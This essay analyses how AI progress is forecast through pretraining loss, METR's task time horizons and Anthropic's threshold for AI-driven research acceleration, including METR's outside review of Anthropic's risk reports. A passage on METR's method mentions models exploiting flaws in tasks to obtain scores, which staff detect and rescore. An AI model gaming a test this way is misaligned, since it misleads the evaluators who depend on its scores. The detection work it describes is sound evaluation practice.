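Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from this simple process of prediction. If he is right, loss is close to the root of what a model can do. It is also much easier to forecast than abilities are. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues found that loss falls as a power law when developers add computing power ("compute"), data or model parameters. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces their plots. A common form of such a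 scaling law is

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the compute used in training and *E* is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, since text is never perfectly predictable. Developers estimate *E*, *A* and *α* from small models.

As a made-up example, suppose *E* and *A* are both 0.5 and *α* is 0.1. One unit of compute then gives a loss of 1.00, ten units give 0.90, a hundred give 0.82, a thousand give 0.75 and ten thousand give 0.70. Before rounding, each drop in loss is 79% as large as the one before. A developer who had trained only the three smallest models could use this pattern to calculate the loss of the largest one before training it.

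OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss on the company's code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Academic researchers have since made similar forecasts at smaller scale. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted the loss of two models from experiments that used 300 times less compute.

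A scaling law relates loss to compute, so turning it into a dated forecast requires further assumptions. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. At that rate, the loss in the example above would fall by 0.10 in the first 17 months, by 0.08 in the next 17, and by less in each later period. Loss should therefore fall more and more slowly even if compute grows at a steady rate.

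Better methods can offset this, because they shift the whole curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model design to a 3.7-fold increase. Forecasting loss several years ahead therefore requires guessing how fast such improvements will come.

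### The fall in loss during 2026

Pachocki's post gives the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-3.5. The table includes the values listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct next tokens.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
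|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The differences in pretraining loss look small given how much more capable a system that makes mathematical discoveries is than GPT-3.5. Much of any text is easy to predict, so models can improve only on the harder parts, where they have to follow an argument or work out what a program does.

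In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model whose loss is lower still.

OpenAI's pretraining loss reached 0.76 in 2026, down from GPT-4's 0.91, years before a forecaster who trusted the earlier trend would have expected. At 0.022 a year, that fall would have taken almost seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023, until about the start of 2030.

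Raschka takes the record as proof that pretraining has not reached a plateau, as he had argued since the previous year. The record does rule out a permanent plateau, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. People who said in 2025 that pretraining had stalled were roughly right about the models OpenAI was selling, though the stall did not last.

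The cause of the acceleration is less clear. If AI were already speeding up the research, that would matter a great deal for forecasts, because the effect could compound. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation and criticises METR's report for omitting it. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and used computing power that it had been unable to exploit before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described "Spud", a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

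The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. gw infers that the 0.76 model, or one sharing its pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. If so, loss fell by 0.15 in the three and a half years after GPT-4, or about 0.04 a year. At the recent pace of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reduce loss from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. At the longer-run average, it would take a year and a half. The internal model has already achieved part of that reduction, which makes the slower estimate look too cautious, but one model is too little evidence to tell whether the fast pace will last.

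Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the recent models fell on the same curve as earlier models, the acceleration would mostly reflect larger training runs. If they fell well below it, OpenAI would have found better methods, though the chart would still not show whether people or AI had found them.

The measurements may also have flaws. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the newer method packed the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would be harder to predict, and a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. This error could hide progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later acceleration look sharper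 than it was. It would not by itself explain why loss fell so far in 2026, and Mowshowitz doubts that the pattern is an artefact.

### From loss to abilities

Even someone who could forecast loss perfectly would not know what the model could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki could place the start of major mathematical results at about 0.76 only because they had already happened. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but that phrase could describe almost any impressive new model, so his prediction will be hard to prove wrong.

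A model's average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on a single task. *Language models scale reliably* found a power law connecting loss to the average error rate over many tasks. Such an average helps a company judge whether its next model will be better overall. It is less useful for predicting when a model will be able to break into a hardened computer network, which is the kind of ability that safety policies cover.

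Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. The most important later stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward it for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason at length before it answers doesn't reduce its measured loss either. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

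In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much the omission matters. He used open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Among reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, scores rose about 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data, which makes OpenAI's choice of code look less worrying.

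Ivanov is unsure whether his estimate applies to companies such as OpenAI. If it does, a forecaster who tracked only pretraining loss would miss about half of the progress, and would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025.

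## METR's measure of task length and its revised growth rate

METR's *time horizon* measures a model's abilities more directly than pretraining loss does, by comparing models with people on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This measure has probably prompted more forecast revisions than any other. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project still considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. METR publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

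### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Longer ones include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) and making a financial program run 30 times as fast (eight hours). A computer scores every task.

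METR first times people doing the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, METR records two hours. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

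METR then runs each AI model about eight times on every task, giving it tools to write and run code, and marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the task to get its score, and rescore them where necessary.

The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. It reaches 80% at a shorter length, where *β*(ln *h* − ln *t*) equals ln 4. For example, a model with an *h* of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.86 would have an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter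 than 50% horizons.

Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

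### How the doubling time fell

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They already had signs of faster growth, since o3 was well above the long-run trend line and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. In August 2025 Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024.

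METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR then published doubling times for the old and new suites.

| Models included in the fit | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
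| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the fall from 196 days to 89 comes from leaving out the older models, which alone lowers the figure by 87 days. The new tasks account for most of the other 20 days, though version 1.1 also covers fewer models, which may explain some of the difference. During 2025, new models lowered the long-run figure on the original tasks only from 207 days to 196, because adding a few points at the end barely changes a line fitted to six years of data.

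The new tasks made the line steeper because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimate for the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. The estimate for GPT-5, released 29 months later, rose from 138 minutes to 214. Between those two models, the horizon doubled every 6.2 months on the old tasks and every 4.9 months on the new ones. METR considers the new suite better overall, but the faster rate is not simply a correction of an error, because METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so version 1.1 measures a slightly different trend.

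METR also moved its tests to the open-source framework Inspect. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower with Inspect than with the old system. But on the new suite, each of the three models that METR tested with both systems had nearly the same horizon in either one, so the switch explains little of the change.

METR's estimates also depend on how it fits its curves. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared several ways of fitting the curves by checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. A version that gave every model the same *β* beat METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. They did not dispute the exponential growth, which appears in a plot of the horizons against release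 dates and does not depend on an assumption in the curves.

### The long-run trend or the recent one

By early 2026, a forecaster could defend a doubling time of three to seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes choosing between such rates for a forecast she made in January. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought growth might have sped up, so her median forecast was 24 hours. The next month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after the previous best model.

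The long-run trend was based on six years of data, while the recent one depended on a handful of models. The recent speed-up could also have been temporary. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with a lot of reinforcement learning. Developers at first used little computing power for it, so they could increase that amount many times over in a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing power, it can grow only about as fast as the total does.

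Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of the four measures, including METR's horizon. On Epoch's own Capabilities Index, the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. These results make it unlikely that the acceleration was peculiar to METR's tasks. However, the measures are not fully independent, because developers train their models to do well on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks.

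Epoch's evidence left the speed of the new trend uncertain. Epoch found that METR's horizon had grown 40% faster since October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, giving roughly fivefold growth in a year, whereas METR's doubling time of 89 days gives about seventeenfold growth. Two forecasters could therefore agree that progress had sped up but differ by a factor of three about the horizon a year later.

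### Twenty months of growth

METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour. Twenty months of growth from there gives

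- 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours, if horizons double every seven months
- 2^(20/4) = 32 hours, if they double every four months.

The reported 27 hours is close to what the faster trend implies and almost four times what the slower one implies. A forecast that extrapolated the headline rate of March 2025 would have been too low.

The comparison is rough, partly because METR measured the start and end points on different tasks. The starting point was also uncertain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025, version 1.1 gives a horizon of 60 minutes, with a confidence interval from 32 to 106. If the true figure was 106 minutes, a seven-month doubling time would have led to about 13 hours, still less than half of 27 hours. The uncertainty is therefore too small to explain the gap from the seven-month trend, but we can't tell whether the doubling time was 3.6 months or four or five. At 3.6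 months, one hour would have grown to 47 hours.

The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave in January for models since 2024, and almost the same as the 109 days from the original tasks. It therefore shows no further acceleration since January, but it doesn't show a slowdown either, because both the models and the tasks changed in between. The November result mainly shows that the fast trend continued for another year and on harder tasks.

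The revised growth rate also brings later milestones closer. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 167 hours in about September 2027. Even if growth slowed again to one doubling every seven months, they would do so around June 2028, at the early end of the original range.

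### Few long tasks and wide intervals

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Few tasks in its suite were long enough for the models of 2026. METR (2026) reported in its February progress report that even in version 1.1, the best models could do almost everything. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no other points before the new tasks came out in November, so forecasters had no new data for six months from the measure they relied on most.

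The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in task lengths as large as the usual difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

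Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If METR had underestimated the length of every task by half, every horizon would be half its true value, but the doubling time would be the same. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon for the same reason. The doubling time would be wrong if the percentage error grew with task length. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them faster and make them look shorter than they are. Recent horizons would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than reported. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

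Doubling the horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the growth after GPT-4 less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, when the leading model already had a horizon of about an hour.

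### Clean tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. METR also rejects that reading. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it compares AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. When METR tested some real issues from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. A model with an eight-hour horizon might therefore be able to do only tasks that take an experienced employee about an hour.

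Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks for "messiness", which includes whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. That similar rate is METR's best answer to the objection. If the real work AI can do is only a tenth as long as the METR tasks it can do, but that length grows just as fast, AI is 3.3 doublings behind on real work, which is only a year at the current rate.

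Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models are much further behind on real work and that the gap is growing. Naam used Epoch's index to extrapolate METR's chart and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research work, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes in that data.

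Much of that difference comes from the extrapolation. METR measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it is between five and six hours, about 27 times OpenAI's figure. The gap is smaller still at 50% reliability. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's. Some of the work that OpenAI's staff gave to agents may also have been impossible for anyone.

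A tenfold gap is still large, but Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasters. In OpenAI's data, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the delay between benchmarks and real work will keep growing. Four months at one company is little evidence for a trend. But METR's evidence of equal growth comes from models released by early 2025 and from tasks that a computer could score, so neither side has yet shown much about messy work in 2026.

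A test by Epoch gives some support to the sceptics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these tests and was not surprised by the results.

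Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. This leaves METR with two awkward kinds of task. Human time stops being a useful scale for tasks that models already do better than people. Tasks that people still do better often have to be judged by hand, and judges can disagree about whether the work is good enough.

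Timing people on longer tasks also takes more hours of skilled work. METR has typically collected about four human attempts per task, so 30 tasks of 27 hours each would take about 3,240 hours, more than it used for the whole original suite. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the hours needed will double at the same rate.

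## Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration

METR's time horizons track the best models from the whole industry. In 2026 Anthropic had to determine whether its own models were improving twice as fast as before because AI was doing part of the research. If so, the company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. In April Anthropic thought it was well short of that threshold, but on November 10 it told prospective shareholders that it had reached it. The public evidence consists of the policy, Anthropic's risk reports and prospectus, and the work of METR's staff, who saw far more internal data than they could publish.

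### How the policy defines a doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, includes a capability threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic would reach it by building models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It would also reach it through "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic made a separate threshold in March 2025 and which now has three conditions:

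- Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research.
- The new rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has actually observed without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

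Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much training compute and a threefold gain from better algorithms, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). To reach that in one year while compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years' worth (3 × 3 × 3). So if AI is the only thing that has changed, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast to double the overall rate. Doubling researchers' productivity is different and easier, according to the policy.

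METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the doubling an "early warning threshold". The name is reasonable, since research at twice the old pace is not itself a catastrophe. But the term more often means a lower threshold, which a company reaches while it still has time to prepare for the main one. In its entry for automated R&D, Anthropic says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds "may be sensible" but sets none, so research at 1.5 times the old pace would not trigger anything.

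### The February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could do all of it. A company that only checks whether a model can replace its researchers could therefore miss a doubling in the pace of research.

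METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evaluations it had run since the model's release and on the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field of research. On the original report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The better evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model, too late for any safeguard that had to be ready before release.

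Outsiders could not have checked the original argument either. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public material, including Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company.

### The fourfold productivity figure for Claude Mythos

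Another staff survey, taken in March, caused a bigger argument. Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI had raised their output, and the median answer was fourfold. But in April, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's tests and risks) that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace. It added that the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not research judgement.

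In its response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research said that a real gain of that size would mean radically shorter timelines. It asked Anthropic to disclose the survey question and how long people had spent answering it. It said that if Anthropic thought the answers meant little, the company should say so or stop putting them in system cards. It also asked for a precise estimate from a named leader, such as Jared Kaplan, of how much AI had sped up the company's research labour.

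Both of Anthropic's statements could be true, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (compute increase)^0.45

With compute held constant, labour has to become 3.5 times as fast before research becomes twice as fast. A fourfold speed-up in labour would make research about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), which is above the threshold. So if the staff's answers were right and referred to labour as defined in the formula, "well short" was wrong. Anthropic had evidently discounted the answers, but it has not published the method behind its own estimate.

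Anthropic had good grounds for discounting self-reported speedups. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a discussion started by the LessWrong user wunan, some readers had already dismissed an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. The 2025 trial is a poor guide to 2026, though. When METR repeated it with newer tools, some programmers withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, so METR (2026) considers the later result a likely lower bound on the speedup.

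Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by basing the estimate on the amount of code produced. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI made nothing else faster, their total output under a standard economic model would be √8, or 2.8, times its old level. Speeding up half a job can more than double its output unless each unit of research needs a fixed amount of code, and in that case code output could not have more than doubled either. The eightfold rise suggests that researchers found uses for the extra code, such as experiments they would once have skipped.

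By Greenblatt's formula, a labour speed-up of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast. The figure for the first quarter, when code output was 5.8 times its old level, gives about 1.6. On these numbers, Anthropic could defend what it wrote in April, but it would not be able to do so for much longer.

The extra code may be worth less than the old code. In METR's trial, programmers allowed to use AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Kwa adjusts for the middle of that range, assumes AI helps less with high-stakes code, and gets a labour speed-up of roughly 1.8 to 2.1, or a research speed-up of 1.4 or 1.5. People at METR also produce a lot of barely useful code that they would never have written by hand, including a program that draws a map of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Even so, Kwa's central estimate was a labour speed-up of about 2.5. In July he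 thought the overall doubling could come "in the next year or so", and Anthropic announced it four months later.

### Two versions of the August report

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's staff also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

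METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. "Less than two" is accurate, but it would also describe 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

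Anthropic did have a reason to place itself below the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, though it thought AI was a key reason the faster trend had continued. That would justify a lower estimate of AI's contribution, but it doesn't justify leaving out that the estimate was so close to two, or that the company thought the figure might be above two.

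METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15, the date the report covers, posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

The estimates Anthropic published in the autumn were lower than 1.97. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a smaller Haiku model. The lower estimates don't necessarily mean that progress slowed. A benchmark trend measures finished models, so it reflects research the company did months earlier, whereas leading indicators are supposed to pick up changes sooner.

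Anthropic then had to describe the same uncertainty to investors. In the first version of its prospectus, on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the amended version of November 2, it added that this had already happened and disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the most thorough outside examination so far. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR did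 not ask for or receive access to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
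| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models or assumptions about task difficulty. Changing the assumptions about difficulty produces estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. Anthropic's models also increasingly score near the maximum on its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

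The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have understated its models' abilities in earlier years, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's series is the better guide. METR also suggested that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration look more durable. The released models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. METR could date each model from the day most of Anthropic's staff got access to it, even if the company never released it. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out the single-jump explanation, and credits them with raising the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

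METR's overall judgement, on which its team was not unanimous, concerned "well-specified tasks", whose results a computer or language model can grade. METR compared October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and considered evidence beyond the index.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that ideas used to take a day or two to implement, so people skipped some experiments that they now run. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

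In informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The answer in March was fourfold, but the questions may have differed, so we can't infer from the increase how much faster anyone became.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling would require a very large speed-up in labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, as in the policy's example, algorithms have to improve up to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty,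 she assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that the labour speed-up needed by now is about tenfold.

This is close to the staff's answer of 12, but an emoji poll and a calculation with several guessed inputs could easily agree by chance. It is harder to reconcile with Kwa's estimate from the amount of code, which was about 2.5 for the second quarter. The speed-up would have had to quadruple in roughly five months. Part of the gap may come from Kwa's assumption that AI did not help at all with work other than coding. Otherwise, either Cotra's formula overestimates the labour needed or something besides AI explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

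METR understood that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding progress back. It expected the acceleration could start to compound, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next.

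### The withheld evidence

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and said it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up their work. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts of future models' scores.

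Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since a description of what makes its research faster would help its rivals, and a safety assessment that sped up the whole industry could do more harm than good. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But the company chose what to redact while preparing to sell shares, and outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction protected safety or the business.

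METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence was therefore inconclusive even to those who had seen it.

METR disclosed further details that bear on its independence. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. The assessment was unflattering to Anthropic, which suggests that these pressures did not determine the result.

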